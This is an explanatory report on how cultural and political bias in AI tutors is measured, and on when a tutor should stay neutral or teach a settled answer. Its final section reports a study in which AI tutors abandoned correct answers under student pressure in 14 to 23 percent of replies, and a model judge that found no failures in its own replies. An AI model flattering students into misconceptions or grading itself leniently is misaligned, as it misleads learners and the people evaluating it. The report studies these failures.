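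Some of that pattern is expected, because people whose usual style is further from the draft have more room to move toward it. The researchers also chose drafts that differed as much as possible, so everyday drafts would probably have less effect. Still, the results suggest that an assistant that writes in a Japanese style could change American writing, just as one that writes in an American style changes Indian writing.

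Both studies measured text that people wrote with the AI's help, and neither tested how they wrote afterwards without it. The AI might make a student's essay less personal without changing how the student writes alone. For example, a student might accept a bland sentence about Diwali to finish an essay quickly but still describe the festival vividly in an exam.

### From online experiments to classrooms

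The participants in these experiments were adults, mostly recruited online. All the experiments on opinions used American political or economic questions, and the two that compared national cultures measured only writing. A student in Nairobi who reads an American-leaning account of colonial rule might respond differently from an American who reads a liberal account of a strike.

Exposure was also brief, usually a summary or two, a short essay or a few messages. The researchers measured opinions soon afterwards, so these results don't show whether the shifts last a month. A tutor with a consistent bias might give a student the same slant in dozens of lessons, and that repetition could strengthen the shifts. But students also get other accounts from teachers, parents and textbooks, and Karell and colleagues suggest that AI's readable style may become dull with repeated use.

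None of these experiments followed students through a course. The trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee lasted two years, but it measured only maths achievement. A better test would randomly assign history classes to a tutor's default version or to one with more balanced accounts, and survey students' opinions before the course, at the end and several months later. Students would also write an essay without the tutor, to show whether they had adopted its phrases and assumptions.

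## How cultural bias in a tutor is measured

Before a school can correct a tutor's cultural bias, someone has to measure its direction and size. Researchers have often used surveys written for people, because a model's answers can be compared with existing answers from dozens of countries. A survey gives a rough picture of a model's default values, but a school also needs to test the tutor's lessons.

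### Placing a model on a map of countries

The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries according to their people's answers to ten survey questions. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, added five of OpenAI's models to it in four steps:

1. They took the ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with a European one. The questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and qualities to encourage in children.
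2. They put all the answers on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the two weighted sums of the ten answers that capture as much of the variation between people as two numbers can. Averaging people's scores gave each of 107 countries a point on the map.
3. They put the same questions to the models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The prompt began "You are an average human being" and told the model to give only a score or an option. For every model except GPT-3, they repeated this with ten wordings, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen".
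4. They applied the same weights to each model's answers, averaged the results and measured the distance to each country.

The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience to authority, to secular ones. Distance is measured in a straight line, so a model at (3, 1) would be √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from a country at (0, −3).

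All five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's, but 4.10 from Jordan's and 3.95 from Ghana's. The models' answers consistently leaned towards self-expression and varied more on the traditional–secular axis. Since the prompt asked the models to answer as an average human being, and most people don't live in countries like Finland, the answers are a poor estimate of what people worldwide think.

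The map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two models at the same point can still give different answers about abortion. A different survey can also place a model closest to different countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared eight models with six countries, using a 24-question survey based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work. Five models came closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4 had been less than one unit from Australia.

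Some of that disagreement comes from the scoring. Hofstede's method adds a constant that the researcher chooses to each score. Changing the constant shifts every model's score by the same amount, which can change which country a model is nearest to.

A short distance between a model's answers and a country's average doesn't always mean that the model reflects that country's values. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries bunched near the middle of the scale. A model that always chose the midpoint would seem to match any country whose average was there. An average can also hide an even split between two opposite views, so Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared the whole spread of a model's answers with the spread in a population.

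### How much of a model's position is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the same ten questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four Chinese models and one adapted for Arabic, and compared the results with a map of 88 countries. A model's answers vary by chance and with small changes in wording, so its position on the map may partly reflect chance or the wording used.

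For each model and question, they measured two kinds of noise. Seed noise is the standard deviation of the answers when the model gets the same prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Wording noise is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instruction, made up of ten phrasings in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They then compared the noise with a "signal", the standard deviation of the different models' average answers to the question:

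noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + wording noise) ÷ spread between models

In an invented example, a model's rating of the importance of God varies by 0.4 points between seeds and 0.8 points between wordings, and the spread between models is 1.0 points. The ratio of the variation within the model to the spread between models is (0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 1.0 = 1.2. Because this is above 1, asking the question once couldn't reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

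The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad could score, or 42%. That count is somewhat too high, because independent sources of noise partly cancel out. Statisticians usually combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would lower the ratio in the invented case to 0.89. With that rule, roughly 37 pairs in the published figures remain above 1, still almost a third.

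A model can have a cultural lean and still have a high noise-to-signal ratio, because the "signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, that spread would be tiny, and even slight noise would produce a high ratio despite the obvious lean.

The Western lean replicated. With neutral wording, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map landed in its self-expressive half. But their exact positions were unreliable. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, though it moved Qwen2.5-3B, the steadiest model, by 0.11. For comparison, GPT-4o and Uruguay are about 1.6 units apart on Tao and colleagues' map. The survey can therefore show that a model answers more like Finns than like Jordanians, but not which European country it most resembles.

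Models built for other regions didn't score near those regions. The three Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored between 1.81 and 3.38 on the self-expression axis, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.28. AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, didn't answer the question about national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place it. When they substituted a middling answer as an illustration, the model's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They suspect that the Western lean reflects the survey more than the training text. But they asked every question in English, so the results don't show how AceGPT would answer in Arabic or Qwen in Chinese.

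Refusals also make bias harder to measure. Llama 3.1-8B declined the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. These are among the questions that best separate countries, so a model that avoids controversial opinions is hard to place among them, even though its lessons could still be strongly biased.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the noise from changes in question format with differences between countries. They gave five models 180 opinion questions, sometimes reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the survey's 15 countries.

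Leaving a neutral option out of a survey can create an apparent bias. When GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries, it seemed to value some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with "No preference" as an option, and GPT-4o chose it every time. The model may have chosen it to avoid the question, so this doesn't prove that it has no preference.

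### Why a survey answer may not predict a lesson

Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict how it behaves in everyday use. They asked for a single score with no explanation, whereas a tutor writes hundreds of words and makes many choices that no survey question covers. Their ten questions would not show, for example, whether a model assumes that students have summer jobs. A model could rate God as unimportant when answering as an "average human being" and still explain Ramadan accurately and respectfully.

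The map also depends on opinions correlating in models as they do in people. Its weights come from human answers, in which strong religious belief often accompanies opposition to abortion. These correlations may not hold in models. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research in which generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

The instability persists when a practical task replaces opinion questions. Khan and colleagues had models choose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models were asked for reasons before giving a rating, their preferences changed significantly on three of the six pairs of values. A school should therefore test a tutor in the form its students will use, with the same system prompt, settings and kinds of question.

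### Paired prompts

The most direct way to test lessons is with paired prompts, two requests that are identical except for one feature:

> I'm in Grade 9 in Nairobi. Explain how compound interest works.

> I'm in Grade 9 in Ohio. Explain how compound interest works.

A single pair of replies proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The tester therefore sends each prompt many times and checks whether replies to the two prompts differ more than replies to the same prompt do. If they do, the difference must come from the student's location, since nothing else changed.

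The feature that is varied can also be the language. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* applied this method to mental health. When models received the same information in English instead of Chinese, they gave more severe assessments of depression and were more likely to recommend a therapist.

Some differences between lessons are appropriate, so the tester has to decide in advance which features may change. A tutor should probably use shillings for a student in Nairobi, but it has no reason to choose easier mathematics. Feedback on identical essays is easier to judge, which is why comparing the words in comments to students with different labels was so revealing.

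Paired prompts, which differ only in the student's country, can miss cultural bias entirely. If the tutor talks to both students about a summer job and moving out for college, the test finds no difference. It measures how the tutor's replies change with the student's country, but not whether its default answer suits the student.

### Company tests of political even-handedness

AI companies use similar methods to check for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as one essay for a policy and one against it. A judge model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets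 a low score.

| Model | Even-handed (%) | Acknowledges opposing views (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 35 |
| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 31 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness, 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic ran some models with their usual system prompt and others without one.

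A model can score high for even-handedness by writing equally good one-sided essays for both sides of an issue. A student usually asks for only one of those essays, and so sees only one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, but only 35% of its answers acknowledged the opposing view.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to measuring framing. It contains about 500 questions, covering each of 100 topics from five political angles, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge model looks for five faults:

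- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another without being asked to
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The judge scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The worst-case scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Uneven coverage was one of the three most common faults.

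OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure includes replies about recipes and computer code, so it can't be used to estimate how often a history lesson would be biased.

Meta's published results are harder to interpret. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes Meta as saying that refusals on debated topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. According to interest.co.nz, Meta also reported that fewer than 1% of responses showed unequal refusals, and that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Yet in Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, more than any other model tested. The two refusal rates could both be right, since the companies used different requests, but a school can learn little from either rate without seeing the requests behind it.

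*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality by whether opposing sides approve of an answer equally. It criticises the company tests for using opaque methods, covering only the American left and right, and not using human ratings. The criticism about opacity is less fair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and its instructions to the judge.

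The American focus matters more for a tutor in another country. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still present American politics as the normal kind. It could also criticise some governments less readily than others, which a test built around American party politics wouldn't detect. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that widely used models were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression.

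A school could use the same method with different topics. For instance, it could ask the tutor for one essay plan arguing that an eldest child should stay to care for ageing parents, and another arguing that the child should take a job abroad. A grader would then compare the reasons, evidence and number of reservations in each plan.

### Counting local examples

Examples are easier to measure than arguments because a grader can count them. In a hypothetical audit, a group of schools in Kathmandu wants to know whether a tutor uses local examples as often for Nepalese students as for American students. The group has the tutor generate 200 lessons for a student in Ohio and 200 for a student in Kathmandu, drawing the topics for each set separately and at random from the same syllabus.

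Before reading the lessons, the graders agree to count an example as local if it uses places, prices, foods or customs from everyday life where the student lives. They find local examples in 176 of the Ohio lessons (88%) and 124 of the Kathmandu lessons (62%), a gap of 26 percentage points.

The gap would be slightly different with another 400 lessons. For two independent sets, the usual 95% margin of error is:

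1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.08

The gap is therefore 26 points, with a margin of error of 8 points, so the true figure is plausibly between 18 and 34. With only 20 lessons in each set, the margin would be about 26 points, as large as the gap.

The formula works only if the lessons are independent of one another. If the schools asked for the same 20 topics ten times each, the tutor might well repeat its examples, and the true margin would be wider. Using the same 200 topics for both students is a good design, but it needs a formula for matched pairs.

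The graders should also record what the other 76 Kathmandu lessons contained. If 46 used a plain number line and 30 used American settings, only the 30 are evidence of an American tilt. The Nepal study's pass/fail rule would have combined the two groups. They should also note how often the same setting, such as a momo stall, comes up.

The result also depends on the reference point. The 26-point gap is between the Kathmandu lessons and the Ohio ones. If Nepal's approved textbooks use local examples in 70% of lessons, the tutor's 62% is only 8 points below the textbooks. The schools have to decide which comparison matters before they can say whether 62% is too low.

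Counting also works for measuring cultural bias on history topics, as it did in the study of disputed inventions, but someone must first list the claimants or facts to look for.

### Measuring which viewpoints an answer covers

Some questions have more than two sides, and a tutor can leave some of them out without favouring either of the main ones. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure this with the OvertonScore. Its name comes from the Overton window, which here means the full set of reasonable answers to a question. For a single answer:

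coverage = viewpoints represented ÷ viewpoints in the window

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, from 0 to 1.

To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view and voted on whether they agreed with other people's statements. A program then grouped people who had voted alike. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. A viewpoint counts as represented if the people who hold it rate the answer at least 4 on average.

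On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represents only the call for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position held by about 5%. Its coverage is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it raises the score to about 0.66. The unweighted score suits a teacher who wants students to meet minority views, while the weighted score suits a teacher who mainly wants to avoid leaving out common ones.

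The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted version. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models represented it raised the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, representing only the most common viewpoint on each question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored below that. The models therefore often failed to satisfy the largest group, perhaps because people who share a view disagree about whether an answer expresses it well.

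Coverage and neutrality can conflict, because a vague, moderate answer may seem neutral while representing hardly anyone's views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to be those that had seemed more politically slanted in an earlier study, with a correlation of −0.41. But the comparison included only seven models, too few to establish a pattern.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints when the user revealed a belief. A school should therefore ask the tutor each question twice, once neutrally and once with a stated belief such as "I think children should always obey their parents."

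A model may be able to express a viewpoint that it leaves out by default. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for when told to, separately from their default position. Most of the models were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions, or for combining free markets with social liberalism. If a tutor argues well for a missing view on request, a better instruction may be enough, but if it can't argue for the view at all, the school may need course material that does.

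The OvertonScore compares an answer with viewpoints collected from participants in the United States. They might produce two viewpoints on arranged marriage where Indian families would produce six, and an answer that represented both American views would get full marks. A school in India would therefore have to collect views locally. The score also suits only open questions, because on a settled question a tutor would score higher for including a popular mistake.

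### Who grades the answers

A person or a model has to judge whether an example is local or an essay is balanced. A judge model can label thousands of answers cheaply, but it was trained on much of the same text as the tutor and may have the same biases. If both models treat a summer job as ordinary, the judge will label the compound-interest lesson neutral.

Judge models can agree with each other because they overlook the same biases, so their agreement doesn't show that their judgments are unbiased. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of decisions about even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent.

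High agreement can also come partly from chance. If two graders each passed 90% of answers at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, and so agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 92% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average even-handedness score in Anthropic's test was close to 90%, so its 92% agreement is probably less impressive than it looks.

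Judges can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude's and GPT-5's grades differed most for Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A tutor that writes one essay and politely avoids the other isn't treating the two sides equally, so a school should cover such cases in the judge's instructions.

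Agreement with people's ratings is better evidence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings, and the resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.88 with the ranking from the participants' own ratings. But they helped Gemini by giving it each participant's written view and ratings of other answers to the same question. All the participants were also in the United States, so the result doesn't show that Gemini could predict what a teacher in Kathmandu would think.

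Telling the judge to grade as a Nepalese teacher may not solve the problem. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented health attitudes more accurately for internet users and for people with more education and income. A judge playing a Nepalese teacher might therefore reflect the views of well-off people in the capital.

A school should check the judge against people from the culture concerned. Two or more local teachers could label the same 100 answers without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. If the teachers agree with each other on 85% of answers but the judge's labels match theirs on only 70%, the judge is failing to detect something the teachers recognise. If the teachers agree on only 70%, the labelling rule is probably unclear, and the school should rewrite it before drawing conclusions about the judge's accuracy.

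The direction of the judge's mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose the judge labels 20% of examples as foreign, and the check shows that it misses one in three of the examples teachers label as foreign. If it never wrongly labels an example as foreign, the true figure is 30%. A published audit should therefore report how often the judge agreed with local graders, who those graders were and which mistakes the judge made.

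### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the lesson. For maths, counting examples and running a paired check on difficulty will catch most of the bias that matters. History lessons also need a list of facts and claimants, and essays on values need tests of balance or coverage.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values survey | A lean in the opinions a model states | Examples, framing and anything else it does in a lesson | Survey answers from each country's population |
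| Paired prompts | Changes caused by the student's country, language or label | Tilt that appears in both answers | The other answer in the pair |
| Count of local examples | How often examples fit the student's surroundings | Whether the examples teach well or repeat a stereotype | Lessons for other students, or a national textbook |
| List of facts or claimants | Omissions from a historical account | Loaded words, order and emphasis | The list, and whoever wrote it |
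| Word comparison | Differences in what feedback emphasises | Whether the feedback is any good | Feedback on the same work with another label or none |
| Even-handedness test | Unequal help for two opposing sides | Other viewpoints, and one-sidedness within a single answer | Equal treatment of the two chosen sides |
| OvertonScore | Viewpoints that an answer leaves out | Factual errors, and views that the people surveyed don't hold | The range of views in the surveyed population |

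## When a tutor should stay neutral and when it should guide

If a student asks whether an eldest child should turn down a job abroad to care for ageing parents, a good tutor sets out the reasons on each side. Doing the same when a student asks whether the climate is warming would mislead the student. The climate question is settled, meaning the evidence justifies teaching one answer, while the question about the eldest child is open because reasonable people still differ on it. A school needs a way to tell settled questions from open ones and a view on how a tutor should handle the open ones. Philosophers of education debated both problems long before AI tutors existed.

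### Stenhouse's neutral chair

In 1967, the English educationalist Lawrence Stenhouse began directing the Humanities Curriculum Project, which prepared materials on war, poverty, the family and similar subjects for students aged 14 to 16. He called a question controversial if it divides students, parents and teachers because it involves a value judgement that evidence can't settle. He wanted the teacher to act as a neutral chair on such questions. Students would discuss a pack of articles, photographs, poems and statistics, and the teacher would ask for reasons, protect minority views and introduce evidence the group had overlooked. The teacher wouldn't give an opinion, because Stenhouse thought a teacher's authority would give it too much weight.

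The philosopher Mary Warnock objected in *The Neutral Teacher* (1975) that students need to watch someone weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion. A teacher who never does this fails to demonstrate the skill the lesson is meant to teach. Stenhouse's defenders can reply that a chair who is neutral about the answer still cares about the quality of the argument and can press students to reach their own conclusions.

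That reply works better for a class than for an AI tutor. The neutral chair relies on other students to disagree, but a student working alone with a tutor has no classmates. The tutor has to supply the missing views itself, and the way it selects and words them can favour one.

### Dearden and Hand on what is reasonable

Stenhouse's approach leaves every value judgement open. Robert Dearden proposed a stricter test in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981). A question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. The number of people who disagree doesn't matter. If it did, enough believers in a flat Earth could make its shape an open question.

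Michael Hand defended this test in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). He argues that education should teach students to believe things because there are good reasons for them. A teacher who presents a well-supported answer as one opinion among several gives students a false picture of those reasons. Hand applies the same test to morality. Some moral rules, such as those against stealing and hurting people, are justified well enough for schools to teach them as correct.

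Someone has to judge which views are contrary to reason, though, and people who disagree about a question often disagree about that too. Hand could reply that schools already make such judgements in every subject, and that going by how many people hold a view would only let the largest group decide. This shows that the judgement is unavoidable, but not that a ministry or an AI company will make it well. A model trained mostly on Western text might treat an argument as unreasonable because it rarely appears in that text.

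### Hess and McAvoy on teachers who share their views

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied about 1,000 students in political discussions at American high schools for *The Political Classroom* (2015). They conclude that whether a teacher should share a political opinion depends on the class and the purpose of the lesson. A teacher who gives an opinion with reasons can show students how to disagree thoughtfully. Hess and McAvoy are more worried about teachers who reveal their views through jokes and sarcasm. Unlike Hand, they consider a policy question open if it is a live issue in elections, courts or legislatures.

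When teachers hide an opinion, it still influences students, who can challenge a stated view more easily than one that only shapes which examples the teacher chooses. Critics of teachers sharing their views worry that students will copy the opinion of the person who marks their work.

The worry about influence is more serious for an AI tutor than for a teacher, because a single model can give the same opinion to a million students. A teacher may reach 150 a year, and the teacher next door may disagree. Stating the opinion openly may not protect students. In the experiment in which people divided a city budget after talking to a biased model, recognising the bias didn't significantly reduce its effect. A tutor has better reason to disclose the standard it follows than to state an opinion. For instance, it could mention that its account of a war comes from the national curriculum.

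### Germany's Beutelsbach Consensus

In 1976, conservative and left-wing educators met in the German village of Beutelsbach to discuss how schools should teach politics. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, recorded three principles on which they seemed to agree. *Der Beutelsbacher Konsens im Wortlaut* reproduces his text:

- Teachers must not overwhelm students with desired opinions and so prevent them from forming their own judgement.
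- Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in the classroom.
- Students must learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence that situation.

Wehling also asked whether teachers should play a corrective role by introducing views that students' political and social backgrounds have left unfamiliar to them. *The Beutelsbach Consensus* (Reinhardt, 2016) turns this into practical advice. In a class that already disagrees, the teacher only has to moderate, and in a hostile one the teacher also enforces rules. If everyone agrees, the teacher should introduce other views. If nobody is interested, the teacher may provoke the class with an opinion but should explain the tactic afterwards.

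A student alone with a tutor is most like a class in which everyone agrees, so the tutor would have to introduce other views. This limits how far a tutor should match a student's culture. Students who take obedience to elders for granted would benefit from hearing the case for choosing one's own path, and those who take independence for granted from hearing the case for duty. The tutor should sometimes present unfamiliar arguments like these, and can use familiar examples to make them easier to follow.

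Teachers often mistake the consensus for a duty to be neutral. Schröder (2025) rejects that reading in *Klimadidaktik und Beutelsbacher Konsens*, a guide for teachers of climate topics. One formula from the original discussion was that the teacher is "not neutral and not overwhelming". In a joint statement published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2021), Germany's party-linked political foundations similarly hold that teachers may make political statements as long as these don't amount to one-sided advertising for a party.

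The consensus is less clear about what counts as a controversy. Wehling himself asked where a legitimate opinion ends and a prejudice begins, and the three principles don't settle that question. They also don't cover cases where politicians dispute something on which scholars agree.

### England's rules on political balance

The *Education Act 1996* requires state-maintained schools in England and Wales to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching (section 406) and to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come up (section 407). The MP Julian Lewis traced the rule to 1986, when a group of peers led by Baroness Cox amended an education bill. Guidance from Slough Borough Council explains that schools can still teach about partisan views but can't encourage pupils to adopt them.

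Balance doesn't have to mean equal time. The New Law Journal reported on a legal challenge to *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change, which the government had sent to schools. In 2007 the High Court allowed schools to show it with guidance notes that corrected some of its claims. The judge interpreted "balanced" as fair and dispassionate.

The Act covers political issues only. Lichten (2018), in *Religion and politics*, complains that schools may not promote a party but may promote a religion. Questions about family duty will often fall outside the Act for the same reason. The Act's section on balance also applies only while pupils are at school or in activities the school organises. A school that uses a tutor in lessons would probably have to consider whether the tutor's answers are balanced, but the wording doesn't clearly cover the same tutor on a student's phone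 at home.

### Four questions a student might ask

Suppose a student in Nepal asks a tutor whether the climate is warming, who invented the radio, whether elders' wishes should outweigh one's own, and whether *chhaupadi* is unjust. Chhaupadi is a custom in parts of western Nepal that requires women to sleep outside the home, often in a shed, while menstruating. Women have died in these sheds from cold, smoke and snakebites, and Nepal's parliament passed a law against the custom in 2017.

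None of the philosophers or public rules addresses all four questions, so the table applies their tests to them.

| Position | Climate warming | Inventor of the radio | Elders' wishes | Chhaupadi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stenhouse | Teach the answer | Teach the evidence | Lead a discussion, give no opinion | Lead a discussion, give no opinion |
| Dearden and Hand | Teach the answer | Teach the facts, leave the credit open | Leave open | Teach that it is unjust |
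| Hess and McAvoy | Teach the answer | Teach the facts, leave the credit open | Leave open, perhaps share a view | Depends on whether it is a live political issue |
| Beutelsbach | Teach the answer, debate the policies | Present the historians' dispute | Stress the view the student hasn't met | Discuss it, but not as a choice between equal views |
| Education Act | No need to balance the finding | No duty of balance | Usually no duty of balance | Balance any political issue it raises |

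The positions agree on climate change, because even Stenhouse wanted neutrality only where evidence can't settle the matter. Schröder likewise treats the measures governments should take as open to debate in class, but not the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Who invented the radio depends on what counts as inventing it. Alexander Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895, and Guglielmo Marconi applied for a patent in 1896 and later built a long-distance system. A tutor can present these settled facts and leave the question of credit open, but it has no good reason to do what models do and mention Popov more often in Russian than in English.

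All five positions allow an open discussion of elders' wishes, but a particular case may be settled even when the general question isn't. A 14-year-old whose elders want her to leave school and marry needs a clear answer and an adult who can help, rather than a list of arguments for and against.

The positions differ most on chhaupadi. Hand's test supports teaching that it is unjust, because the harm is severe and the arguments for it are weak. A teacher following Stenhouse would give no opinion. Stenhouse's own project ran into trouble with this approach when it prepared materials on race. Critics doubted that a teacher could or should be neutral about racism, and the project's sponsor declined to publish the materials. On Hess and McAvoy's test, the answer depends on the country's politics, so the same custom could be a settled matter in one country and open to debate in another.

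A test based on agreement can also protect an unjust custom. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge the values in a text, using a set of 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Annotators decided whether each issue was global or regional, and whether it was a matter of consensus or of pluralism. Answers had to stay firm on consensus issues, but on pluralist issues they had to include missing perspectives and respect local laws and feelings. A tutor could use a similar procedure. But Chen and colleagues count an ethical convention as a possible basis for regional consensus, so in a village where everyone accepts chhaupadi, the tutor could end up treating the custom as a matter of consensus.

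A tutor that condemns chhaupadi should apply the same test to customs in rich countries. A school could check this by asking it whether American universities act unjustly when they favour applicants whose parents studied there. That practice does much less harm than chhaupadi, so a different answer might be right. But if the tutor regularly judges Nepalese customs while describing American ones as "debated", it is probably biased.

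### False balance

False balance means presenting views as equally credible when the evidence for them is unequal. A tutor could do so in two polite sentences:

> Some scientists think that humans are warming the climate, while others think the changes are natural. Look at both sides and decide for yourself.

There are scientists who hold each view, but the reply hides the fact that almost all climate scientists hold the first. A better answer separates the finding from the policy:

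> The climate is warming, mainly because people burn fossil fuels. Governments still disagree about how fast to cut emissions and who should pay.

According to research Schröder cites, false balance can confuse people and weaken their trust in well-supported findings. It can also make a false claim seem more accurate by repeating it, even to people who have seen a correction. A tutor can still discuss such claims. Schröder's model teacher spends a double lesson on climate denial so that students learn to recognise it, and lets them state any opinion.

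Models can also create false balance on moral questions. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) asked models about 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted direct answers. GPT-4o gave them 64.6% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. These models date from 2024, and GPT-4o labelled the answers, with only a small human check. Still, a tutor that treats basic rights as one opinion among several would poorly serve a student asking about chhaupadi.

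The opposite error is to teach an open question as settled. People who complain of false balance sometimes want that. In the study by Stray and colleagues, one participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers (public money that parents can spend on private schools) because "there are not two sides of this coin". But American voters disagree about vouchers, and much of the disagreement is about values. A complaint about false balance is therefore only a reason to check whether the question is settled.

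### Does a tutor hold firm when the student pushes back?

A tutor that starts with the right answer to a settled question may still abandon it when a student objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested this with the EduFrameTrap benchmark, which covers 360 misconceptions, 60 each in maths, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science.

Each test is a short dialogue in which a student states a misconception, such as that a moving ball needs a constant force to keep moving, and the tutor responds. The student then pushes back by using advanced terms from another context, such as relativity, by citing their notes or teacher, or by asking the tutor not to tell them they are wrong. The researchers varied how confident the student sounded and judged whether the tutor's final reply still corrected the misconception.

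GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. Their overall rates were almost the same, but they gave way to different kinds of pressure:

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 gave way (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced terms from another context | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8 | 15.3 |
| Plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1 | 8.9 |

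When students used advanced terms, Claude gave way more often if they sounded unsure (27.0% of the time) than if they sounded sure (14.3%).

The 14.1% figure may be too low. The same two models acted as judges, and GPT-5.2 found no failures in its own replies. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 cases in which the judges disagreed and counted 520 as failures. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and counted 10 as failures. If the other replies that passed had the same failure rate, the true figure would be about 23%. But some of these cases are hard to classify, because a gentle correction can look like giving in, and the researchers made the final decisions themselves.

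Language models wrote the misconceptions, and the simulated students' objections came from templates, so real students may push back differently. Both companies have since released newer models. The researchers didn't measure whether the tutor's replies left students with lasting misconceptions.

Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher, for instance on notation, and should correct students kindly. But a tutor shouldn't let politeness replace the correction. This matters for cultural calibration because an instruction to respect elders and avoid embarrassing students could make a tutor more likely to give way. Such an instruction should change the tone of a correction but not its content.

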